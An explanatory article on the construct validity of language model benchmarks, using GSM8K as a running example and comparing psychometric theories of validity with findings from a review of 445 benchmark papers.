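# Construct Validity of Language Model Benchmarks

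## What a benchmark score is meant to show

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare computer systems. Benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, yield scores for mathematical reasoning, medical knowledge, social bias and much else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that these scores shape decisions about which models to adopt and what to research, as well as broader accounts of AI progress. All of these uses assume that a score for mathematical reasoning, for example, reflects mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports that assumption. Psychologists developed the concept for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have borrowed it.

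In a reasoning test, a program sends the model a question, the model returns some text, and another program marks the text right or wrong. Nobody observes the reasoning itself, so anyone who draws a conclusion about reasoning from these marks has to make several choices, each of which can go wrong separately.

### Phenomenon, task, metric and claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) names four parts in this chain and uses them to review 445 benchmarks. The *phenomenon* is the ability of interest, the *task* is what the model has to do, the *metric* is the rule that turns its answers into a score, and the *claim* is what someone concludes about the phenomenon from that score. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. It is easy by present standards, but simple enough to show all four parts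 at once.

The phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes as a critical weakness of the language models of the time. The task is to answer short word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Of the about 8,500 problems, 1,000 are test items (an item is a single question) and the rest are for training.

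In one of the paper's sample problems, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Half the people drink three sodas each, two people drink four each and one drinks five. The task is to find how many sodas are left. Tina starts with 36 and the party drinks 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, so the correct answer is 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gets 11.

That slip matters because the metric is exact match, in which a program compares the model's final number with the answer key and ignores the working. A model that reasoned perfectly on the soda problem would be marked wrong. Such cases should be rare. Cobbe and colleagues had workers re-solve every problem, repaired or dropped the ones on which answers disagreed, and estimated from a further check that 1.7% still contained serious errors or ambiguities. They also observed that some solutions reach the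 correct number through flawed reasoning, and exact match gives these full credit.

If a model gets 900 of the 1,000 test items right, it has solved 90% of these problems. We need some reason to think the items are typical of school word problems before we can conclude that the model is good at them, and much more evidence than GSM8K can provide to conclude that it can reason. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they ask for greater clarity where the interpretation extends from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

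### Reliability and construct validity

The phenomenon in this scheme is what psychologists call a *construct*, an ability or property that a score should reflect but that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape. The *stated construct* is what a benchmark's authors or users say it measures, and the *measured construct* is whatever the differences in score depend on. Most arguments about validity are about how much the two differ.

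*Reliability* is the extent to which scores "are consistent over replications of a measurement procedure" (*Reliability in Educational Measurement*, 2026). It differs from validity because a test can give perfectly consistent scores while measuring the wrong thing.

Imagine a benchmark that its author presents as a test of legal reasoning. It has 100 disputes between tenants and landlords, and the model has to name the side that should win. The author took the disputes from a tenants' advice column, which mostly printed cases that tenants won, so "tenant" is the right answer to 90 of them. A program that always prints "tenant" scores 90 every time, while a program that weighs the facts of each case and gets 15 wrong scores 85. Repeating the test would not expose the problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, makes the general point that reliability is necessary,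 but a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically under-covering its construct.

The invented test has both classic faults. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct, in this case a habit of siding with tenants. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the test leaves out part of the construct, in this case legal reasoning about wills, crimes and taxes.

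GSM8K has milder versions of both, and how much they matter depends on the stated construct. Cobbe and colleagues found that arithmetic slips were a common source of errors. These slips are irrelevant to a test of reasoning, and the researchers gave their models a calculator to reduce them, but multiplication belongs in a test of school mathematics. The problems also require nothing beyond early algebra, which is enough for a test of school word problems but leaves a very large gap in a test of mathematical reasoning in general.

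Accounts of validity differ, but researchers who test language models mostly look for the same few kinds of evidence. *Content* evidence is about coverage. Lawyers could read the 100 disputes and judge how well they sample legal reasoning. *Convergent* evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as other tests of legal reasoning. *Discriminant* evidence is a weaker relation to measures of different constructs, such as a spelling test. *Criterion* evidence links the score to an outcome that matters outside the test, for instance whether lawyers can use the model's drafts without rewriting them.

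Convergent evidence is harder to use with AI benchmarks. In the textbook case, a psychologist compares a new test with an established one that already has evidence behind it. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have such evidence, so a new one can only agree with something that may itself be invalid. Two legal tests drawn from tenants' advice columns, for example, would agree closely even if neither were a valid measure of legal skill. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, since two benchmarks for "reasoning" may rest on different but equally defensible ideas of what reasoning is.

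### What the model has seen and what it may use

A score also depends on the model's history and on the conditions of the test. *Training contamination* means that benchmark items or their answers were in the model's training data, so the model may recall an answer it was supposed to work out. This can happen without developers intending it, because GSM8K is public and developers gather training text in bulk from the web. Bean and colleagues think contamination has probably helped to raise GSM8K scores over time, and cite a drop in performance on a new set of similar problems. Rerunning the test will not reveal contamination, because a model repeats a memorised answer at least as consistently as one it works out.

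In *closed-book* testing, the model answers from what it learned in training, without tools or search. Many tests allow more help through a *scaffold*, the software testers put around a model: prompts, tools, memory, search, and rules for retrying.

Even in 2021, the scaffold could matter as much as the model. Besides the calculator, Cobbe and colleagues tried having one model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, a "verifier" trained to recognise correct solutions, pick the most promising one. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) did slightly better than a model with 175 billion that answered once. Smaller choices also affected scores. When the researchers trained the 6-billion model to give its final answer without writing out the steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Fixing a few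 bugs in the calculator raised the results with the verifier by about 1%.

A statement that a model "scores 55% on GSM8K" is incomplete because the score can depend on which calculator the tester uses. Bean and colleagues would prefer the model to output a mathematical expression and the scoring program to evaluate it, so that the choice of calculator does not affect the score.

### How the question reached the field

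Concern about the validity of language benchmarks grew around 2020, when models had little room left to improve on the best-known tests. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) was a suite of nine English-language tasks, and scores on its public ranking soon approached or passed human performance on all nine. Its successor, SuperGLUE, invited other researchers to submit tasks but had to exclude most of them from its ranking because BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. Yet top-ranked systems could fail badly on simple questions that other researchers had written to test the same skills.

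Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, called the state of evaluation "broken" and set out what a sound benchmark needs. A good score should imply that the model is good at the task. The answer key should be correct and unambiguous, and the test should have enough items, and hard enough ones, to tell two models apart. The benchmark should also reveal harmful social biases and should not give anyone a reason to build a biased system.

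On validity they were frank that they knew of "no simple test" for it. At a minimum, they wrote, the items should cover the full range of language in the chosen domain and give a plausible way of testing every behaviour that the task calls for. They should also be free enough of accidental cues that a system cannot come near human scores without those behaviours. (The invented legal test fails on this last point.)

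A benchmark needs an unambiguous answer key because people can disagree about the right answer. Most American speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some would argue that it does. A model that has studied thousands of training examples can learn which answer the annotators usually gave. It can then outscore any single annotator who reports an honest judgement, which looks like superhuman understanding. A benchmark also needs enough items to detect small improvements. Detecting a rise from 80% to 81% correct takes a few thousand items. A rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors but takes far more items to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items, each labelled by ten annotators, would cost over $1 million.

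They also argued against a popular remedy of the time, keeping only the items that an existing model got wrong. This guarantees low scores for a while, but it does not make the test valid. It can remove items that test skills the task requires but the existing model has already mastered. It can also favour a new model that makes different mistakes over one that makes fewer, because the filter has removed the items that the new model gets wrong and the existing model got right.

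Later that year, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that benchmarks treated as measures of "general" ability were beyond repair. Their main cases were GLUE and ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They thought adding items would not fix such a benchmark, just as adding rooms would not make the museum complete.

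Much of the paper concerns how the contents of benchmarks were chosen. GLUE started from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, which were filtered mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The final set contained nothing on pragmatics (how context shapes what a speaker means). ImageNet's categories came almost entirely from WordNet, an English word hierarchy that other researchers had built for another purpose, and 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States. Earlier shared tests in speech recognition and translation were tied to a definite practical job. "General language understanding" has no such job, yet Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its model's result on SuperGLUE "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

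The weaker part of this argument is that the datasets are finite. An opinion poll is finite too, but a thousand well-chosen people can represent a country because the pollster knows which population they come from. GLUE and ImageNet had no comparable population of "language tasks" or "things to see" to sample from, and that criticism seems right insofar as people read the scores as general. But the paper is a position paper built on two main examples, and it could not show how far success on one set of tasks carries over to others in practice.

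The two papers agree more than their tone suggests. Bowman and Dahl also had in mind benchmarks for a specific task, language variety and topic, and they conceded that there is no general way to prove that a concrete benchmark faithfully measures an abstract task. Since researchers can only run concrete benchmarks, they saw no choice but to make those benchmarks correspond more closely to the abstract tasks. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for narrow, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, including purpose-built test suites, error analysis and ablation (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes).

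*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the systematic lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". That is too strong, because missing evidence leaves the meaning of a score open but does not show that the usual interpretation is false. NIST, the American standards institute, was more measured in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026. It described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Researchers have also begun to test construct validity empirically. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models in the same order.

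## Theories of what makes a measurement valid

Desai and colleagues looked for agreement between benchmarks. Whether such agreement is good evidence of validity depends on what validity is. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1950s, and researchers who test language models have adopted three of their answers. These answers lead to different conclusions about a claim such as "this model reasons well because it scores 90% on a reasoning benchmark".

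### Cronbach and Meehl: a place in a network

An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks can check the test just by seeing whether the people who do well on it become good workers. A psychologist who thinks a questionnaire measures anxiety cannot check it this way, because no single behaviour is the same thing as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases like the psychologist's.

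They answered that we say what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs, such as what brings it on, how anxious people behave, and which other traits go with it. They called such a system of laws a *nomological network*. The laws may be loose statistical ones, and some may link one unobservable trait to another, but part of the network has to yield testable predictions.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.) The test might measure anxiety or how much students care about academic success. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the test measured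 how much students care about academic success, scores should have correlated with career aims, so anxiety is now the better explanation.

To defend the claim about the model in this way, a researcher would first write down what reasoning should correlate with and what it should be independent of. She would then need scores from many models, since she can't compute these correlations from one. She could also examine how training affects the score. Cronbach and Meehl discuss pupils who are coached for a mental test. If the coaching also improves their schoolwork, the rise in scores does not count against the test, but if it improves only their test-taking, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. When a developer trains a model on thousands of puzzles in the style of the benchmark, the researcher can likewise ask whether the model gets better at other reasoning tasks or only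 at the benchmark.

The result would be a degree of validity, and usually a rough one. Suppose we define reasoning as independent of factual recall, and the benchmark correlates .40 with a recall test. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in benchmark scores has nothing to do with reasoning. If the benchmark also correlates .60 with some task that plainly calls for reasoning, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. The truth is then somewhere between 36% and 84%. (Cronbach and Meehl do this sum for a test of creativity.)

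Cronbach and Meehl recognized that when a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone doesn't reveal which. They allow researchers to revise the theory but insist on fresh data to test the revision. Otherwise, researchers could rescue any test by redescribing what it measures.

### Messick and Kane: the inferences people draw

Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, built their accounts around this idea. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes Messick's validity as a judgement of how well the evidence, including the consequences, supports the interpretation and use of a score. Kane asks for an explicit argument that sets out every step from the score to the conclusion,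 and then a check of whether each step and assumption holds.

On this view, the claim about the model is too vague to assess. As with GSM8K, a claim about further questions from the same source needs much less evidence than one about reasoning in general. If the claim means that a firm can rely on the model to plan its deliveries, it also needs evidence about delivery planning and the consequences of mistakes. So whether a benchmark is valid depends on which claim its scores are used to support.

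### Borsboom: an attribute that causes the score

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that validity theory had become needlessly complicated. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test and doesn't depend on what people infer from the scores, just as a thermometer's response to temperature doesn't depend on how people interpret its readings.

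On this view, the 90% is a valid measure of reasoning only if the model scores 90% *because* it reasons well. High correlations can't show this. If larger models both know more facts and solve more puzzles, a trivia quiz will correlate with reasoning tests without measuring reasoning. Borsboom and his co-authors therefore want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects the score, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. In his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom also wrote that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork", too vague to define a concept.

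The causal account is hard to satisfy even for tests of people. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* argues that a model of differences *between* individuals doesn't describe causes *within* any one of them. Likewise, even if differences in reasoning explain why some language models outscore others on a benchmark, it doesn't follow that reasoning produced a particular model's answers. Establishing that requires studying what happens inside the model.

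### Do networks suit language models best?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, makes the fullest case for choosing Cronbach and Meehl's account. Against the causal account, he argues that nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He argues that Messick's and Kane's accounts help researchers scrutinise conclusions about reasoning but offer little help in saying what reasoning is. Researchers can use a nomological network to say what reasoning is without making any claim about what exists inside the model.

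Kane's view is fairly close to the network view because, as Freiesleben notes, Kane also thought that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them. The more important disagreement is between theories that base validity on these networks and theories that base it on causes.

For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a widely used theory that arranges human cognitive abilities in three levels. At the bottom are narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or judging a syllogism. In the middle are broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. At the top is a single general factor, which accounts for why people who do well on one ability tend to do well on the others. A researcher would build a benchmark for each reasoning task, check it against other benchmarks for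 the same task, and take a weighted average of the results as the reasoning score. She would then check whether models that score well on reasoning also score well on working memory, as the theory predicts, and whether reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence. A score of 90% on a syllogism benchmark would therefore describe performance on one task, and the researcher would need the remaining steps to support the claim that the model reasons well.

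Freiesleben borrows a human theory because people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense, however a technical paper defines it. He admits that the theory's relations may not hold in a system built so differently, and there is some evidence that they hold only in part. Reynolds reports an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on 12 tests, which found a strong general factor but no interpretable pattern in the four narrower factors beneath it. This supports the top level of the human model but counts against the middle level, which includes reasoning. A preliminary analysis by Krakauer, also reported by Reynolds, suggests that even the general factor weakened after models trained to reason at length arrived.

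Jung and colleagues, as Reynolds recounts, found a more troubling result when they gave language models attitude questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. Scores for sexism and racism correlated at .47, much as the theory of these traits in people predicts. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behaviour in matched practical tasks, the order for both traits ran opposite to the questionnaire rankings. Cronbach and Meehl could answer that behaviour belongs in the network too, so these questionnaires failed. That seems right, but it means that a network made up only of benchmarks can fit the theory even when the benchmarks aren't valid.

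I think the human model is sensible only as a first hypothesis. If language models keep violating it, researchers can conclude that the models lack reasoning in the human sense, conclude that the benchmarks are bad, or revise the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, which is fair given how little validation most of them have had. But he accepts that revising the network changes what "reasoning" means, and the more researchers revise it, the less reason they have to start with a human theory.

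He is also a little too optimistic about data. Psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests. Researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same models, but this doesn't give them more independent models to test. Many models share training data or descend from one another, and Reynolds warns against counting comparisons among related models as separate replications.

### Could interpretability revive the causal account?

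A defender of Borsboom could hope that interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, will find the attribute that causes the scores. Freiesleben considers this reply and finds the results too narrow so far. Researchers have traced the mechanisms behind facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but he thinks they have not reliably mapped internal structures onto anything as broad as reasoning.

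This objection rests on current evidence, so further discoveries could overturn it. Researchers can disable a component of a language model and rerun the benchmark, which is much easier than the human equivalent. Cronbach and Meehl cite a study in which patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on a maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. The maze's inventor took this as a sign that the test measured the ability to plan. The corresponding finding for a language model would be a mechanism whose removal impairs performance on syllogisms, sequences and planning all together, but not on factual recall. To validate the benchmark for comparing models, researchers would also have to show that differences in this mechanism account for the differences in score.

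They might find instead that each task has its own unrelated mechanism. On Borsboom's account, no benchmark could then measure "reasoning" in models, since the attribute wouldn't exist. Freiesleben calls this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. That is a reason to keep the word, but it doesn't show that a benchmark measures reasoning. His better argument is that a causal structure, if one exists, should produce correlations, so a valid benchmark must at least fit the network. Failing this condition counts against a benchmark on either account. A benchmark that meets it still has the trivia-quiz problem, and I think Borsboom has the stronger position there.

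### When one step fails

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) follow Kane and set aside the causal question. They write a benchmark argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. The main task is to spell out A, which they do by dividing the argument into steps.

Concluding from a benchmark score that a model can reason takes at least three steps. The first, *generalization*, infers from a score of 90% on these questions that the model would score about 90% on further questions of the same kind. This holds if the questions are independent of the model, come from a random sample and are numerous enough. *Extrapolation* extends the claim to other reasoning benchmarks and needs evidence that performance holds up on them. *Conceptualization* moves from benchmarks to reasoning itself,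 which requires an argument that the tasks capture what is essential to reasoning and that the metric reflects success at it. For a construct as theoretical as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also ask for a theory of what it is and how it relates to other constructs. Following Kane, they compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, because one failing step can bring down the inference even if the others are sound.

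Their study of the Fragile Families Challenge shows how this happens. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using survey data on about 4,200 families. All did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. The evidence that these models couldn't predict the outcomes is fairly solid, since the outcomes were unpublished at the time and other studies had mostly found similar results. But it doesn't establish that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The survey recorded nearly 13,000 features, a huge number for so few families, and it still missed things that mattered. One girl got better grades than predicted because of strong support from people outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't covered. The researchers conclude only that predictions from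 the data typically available are very likely to be poor.

The best reply to the bridge picture is in the paper that proposed it, which acknowledges that its conditions are sufficient but that weaker ones may be enough. If A is false, we can't use the formula to conclude anything about I. A model that saw the test questions in training may still reason well, but this argument no longer supports that conclusion. Researchers can also make a more modest claim. When the ImageNet photograph test was rebuilt from scratch, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores were therefore a good guide to which model was better, though not to absolute accuracy. Ranking models is less helpful for judging whether one "reasons well", because the best of several models may still reason badly.

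### When every step holds

Reynolds raises a different problem. We can have good grounds for each of two inferences without having good grounds for chaining them together (in his notation, Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)). This matters for AI because the inferences often come from different organisations. For instance, a developer tests the model, and a law firm tests its own lawyers' checks.

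Each step in a validity argument can be well supported even though the steps together don't establish the conclusion. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the tester supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a research tool. These findings don't show that the checked memos are reliable. If the tool overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both findings are true.

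In other cases the steps do meet and the combination still goes wrong. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether a defect survives the lawyers' review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B).

One study may give P(D | B), the rate of defective drafts at each score, and a second gives P(Z | D), the rate at which defects survive review. But the formula uses P(Z | D, B), the rate at which defects survive review at each score, and that rate may depend on the system.

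A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A high-scoring system produces 50 defective drafts in 1,000, a low-scoring one produces 450, and reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90%. If that rate applied to both systems, 5 defects would survive from the high scorer and 45 from the low scorer. But suppose the high scorer mostly omits cases, an error that is hard to notice, while the low scorer mostly invents them. Reviewers might then catch only 20 of the high scorer's 50 defects and 430 of the low scorer's 450, leaving 30 from the high scorer and 20 from the low scorer. The prediction would rank the systems in the wrong order even though every figure in the two studies was correct.

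One objection is that this adds nothing to Kane, who already asked for every assumption in an argument to be stated and supported. Reynolds largely agrees, but answers that Kane's warning about the weakest link in a chain assumes that the links form a chain, which somebody has to check when the studies come from different sources. A stronger objection is that the second failure is an instance of the first, because if the researchers had recorded omissions and inventions separately, they would have seen that "defect" meant different things for the two systems. Reynolds accepts that separate records would fix the problem, though they help only if someone suspects in advance that the distinction matters.

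The principle also does not establish how often such combinations fail. Reynolds constructed both of his main examples, and an inference that lacks a guarantee can still be right most of the time. Many decisions can avoid the problem through direct testing, which Reynolds himself recommends. The law firm can run a sample of its own requests through the tool and its lawyers, then count the defects in the finished memos. If there are few enough, it can use the tool for requests of that kind without settling whether the model reasons well.

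## What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues checked how often developers of language model benchmarks provide what is needed for the kind of argument Kane asks for. In their review, 29 specialists in machine learning and language processing read 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark, and answered the same questions about every paper.

### How the reviewers chose and read the papers

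The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "language model" or "LLM". Many of these presented a new technique and only reported its benchmark results, so the team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the papers by title and abstract. This step removed 1,251 papers that did not create a benchmark, 92 that needed material other than text and images, and 324 that were mainly about something else. The reviewers checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

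To check the model's filtering, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers themselves. The model had kept eight of the nine papers it should have kept, along with two it should have dropped. Reviewers later removed papers the model had wrongly kept, but nobody recovered the ones it had wrongly dropped. If it missed one in nine throughout, about 55 eligible papers are missing, though nine papers are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Losing 55 papers would hardly change the review's percentages unless those papers were unusual.

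Each reviewer received papers in their own field and filled in a *codebook*, a fixed questionnaire about the phenomenon, the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the sorting.

For 46 randomly chosen papers, two reviewers filled in the codebook independently. On average they agreed 68.1% of the time, but some of that is luck, since two people answering a yes/no question by tossing coins will agree half the time. A *kappa* statistic corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The team used the Brennan–Prediger version:

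κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree, and k is the number of possible answers. If they agree on 75% of papers for a yes/no question, κ is 0.5. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. But κ varied widely between questions, and agreement was poor on several of the questions that produced the best-known findings.

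| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks | κ for the question |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 0.32 |
| The task is a complete real-world task | under 10% | 0.15 |
| Some or all items come from convenience sampling | 39.3% | 0.12 |
| The metric is exact match, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.51 |
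| The paper reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |
| The authors give evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| The paper compares models with humans | 32.4% | 0.61 |

### Definitions, tasks and scores

The first row is the least reliable. Two reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, less than the roughly 66% expected if each had said "yes" to a random 78.2% of papers. The 78.2% could still be roughly right if mistakes in both directions cancelled out. But the reviewers evidently had no shared idea of what counts as a definition, even though the study faults benchmarks for unclear definitions.

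A "contested" definition is one that other researchers would dispute, as they do for "harmlessness". Definitions are contested mostly because the field doesn't agree on its terms. A benchmark author who picks one definition and sticks to it has done what Bean and colleagues recommend. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), blurs the difference between contested and missing definitions when it describes around half of the benchmarks as testing abstract ideas "without clearly defining what those terms mean". In the paper, about 22% of benchmarks had no definition, and another 37% had a contested one.

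Turning a plain-language request into a working database query is a complete real-world task. Other benchmarks used partly realistic tasks, such as shopping errands on a mock website or exam-style science questions, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as working out what the characters in an invented conversation believe. A constructed task can isolate an ability that real work mixes with others, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how a model will do at real work.

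Almost any claim based on a benchmark depends on how its items were chosen. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the items came from data that happened to be readily available, which is called *convenience sampling*, and in another 27.0% some of them did. The review's recommendations mention only the 27.0%, and *EvalSafetyGap* repeats it, which makes the practice look rarer than the results suggest. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks had any items drawn at random from a defined set. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers.

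Exact match was the only metric in 40.7% of benchmarks. It suits a question with a single numerical answer, but not a request for advice. Language models graded at least some of the answers in 17.1% of benchmarks, and people did in 13.0%.

Readers can easily read too much into the 16.0% figure, because some differences are clear without a statistical test. If one model gets 400 of 1,000 items right and another gets 800, the difference is not luck. But without an error estimate, readers can't tell whether a lead of one or two points is meaningful, and such leads often decide which model ranks first.

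About half of the papers gave some evidence of validity, but the standard was low. Authors only had to suggest, for instance, that their design captured what users want. Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, for example by checking a medical exam score against how well the model supports doctors. The review reports that 31.2% of benchmarks included a comparison with "a more realistic setting", but according to the appendix, most of these are 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic. A comparison with realistic use is the criterion evidence that a hospital or law firm would most want, so its scarcity may be the most serious finding in the review.

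One result in the appendix is more favourable to benchmark authors. The reviewers judged that the claims in 435 papers fitted the scope of the paper's own definition and that those in only 18 did not (the counts add up to slightly more than 445). They agreed well on this question (κ = 0.85). So if people read too much into benchmark scores, the papers that introduce the benchmarks may not be the main cause. But the question was only about consistency, so a paper that defines reasoning very broadly and then claims to measure it passes even if its tasks test little of it.

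Bean and colleagues conclude that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. This is true but not very informative, since statistical weaknesses alone affect 84% of the papers.

### GSM8K against the eight recommendations

The review gives benchmark authors eight recommendations, with a checklist: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, build a representative dataset, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. It applies them to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, as an example.

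GSM8K has a clear definition. Cobbe and colleagues describe the problems and say they are meant to probe "informal reasoning ability". They trace the difficulty to two sources, interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, but don't measure these separately. A model that gets the soda problem wrong may have reasoned badly or misread who drank what. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much each problem relies on each skill.

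GSM8K does better than many benchmarks at measuring only the phenomenon it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required at least some answers in a machine-readable format such as JSON, so a model could solve a problem and still be marked wrong for misplacing a bracket. GSM8K requires only a number, and the calculator reduces arithmetic slips, the main source of error unrelated to that phenomenon.

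The appraisal seems lenient about the dataset. Bean and colleagues credit the varied seed questions and the checks by human workers, and ask only for reworded versions of the problems. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had generated the seed questions, and the hired writers could use them as they were, adapt them or ignore them. Cobbe and colleagues also measured the similarity between problems to discourage writers from reusing templates. These steps make the problems varied, but a varied dataset can still contain far too few problems about fractions. To make it representative, Cobbe and colleagues would have had to define the population of school word problems and sample from it.

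GSM8K meets the criterion on reused data because its creators built it from scratch. The machine-written seeds complicate this a little, since Bean and colleagues advise extra checks for contamination when a language model has generated items. GSM8K falls short on contamination because it lacks a set of unpublished items and a *canary string*, a distinctive sequence of characters that developers can search for in their training data. Bean and colleagues recommend both.

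GSM8K does well on statistics because Cobbe and colleagues reported averages and standard deviations (a measure of spread), in most cases over three runs, though they ran the largest model with a verifier only once. Under the checklist, authors should also show that they have enough items to detect the differences that interest them, and Cobbe and colleagues did not show this.

Cobbe and colleagues did no systematic error analysis either; they printed some wrong solutions but didn't sort the failures by cause. Other researchers did this later and used the results to improve models. Error analysis is also evidence about validity, because if most failures came from misread questions, GSM8K would be closer to a reading test than its name suggests. Cobbe and colleagues explain how the benchmark improves on earlier mathematics datasets in quality and size, but not how school mathematics relates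 to logical reasoning in general.

Despite these gaps, their favourable verdict on GSM8K as a test of school mathematics is reasonable, since such a modest claim doesn't require a benchmark to satisfy every item on the checklist. But the checklist can't produce a verdict by itself, because somebody has to decide which gaps matter for the claim at hand. The most damaging evidence against GSM8K, the drop in scores on a new set of similar problems, came from testing models. A careful reader of the original paper could have seen that contamination was possible, but not that it had probably happened.

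### Reading papers and testing models

The same limit applies to all 445 benchmarks, because the reviewers judged how authors designed and described their tests but did not rerun the tests or check the answer keys. A test can therefore be better or worse than its paper suggests. Some press coverage missed this, including Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*, which reported that most popular benchmarks are often unreliable and misleading. The review gives reasons to suspect that some are, but it can't show how many.

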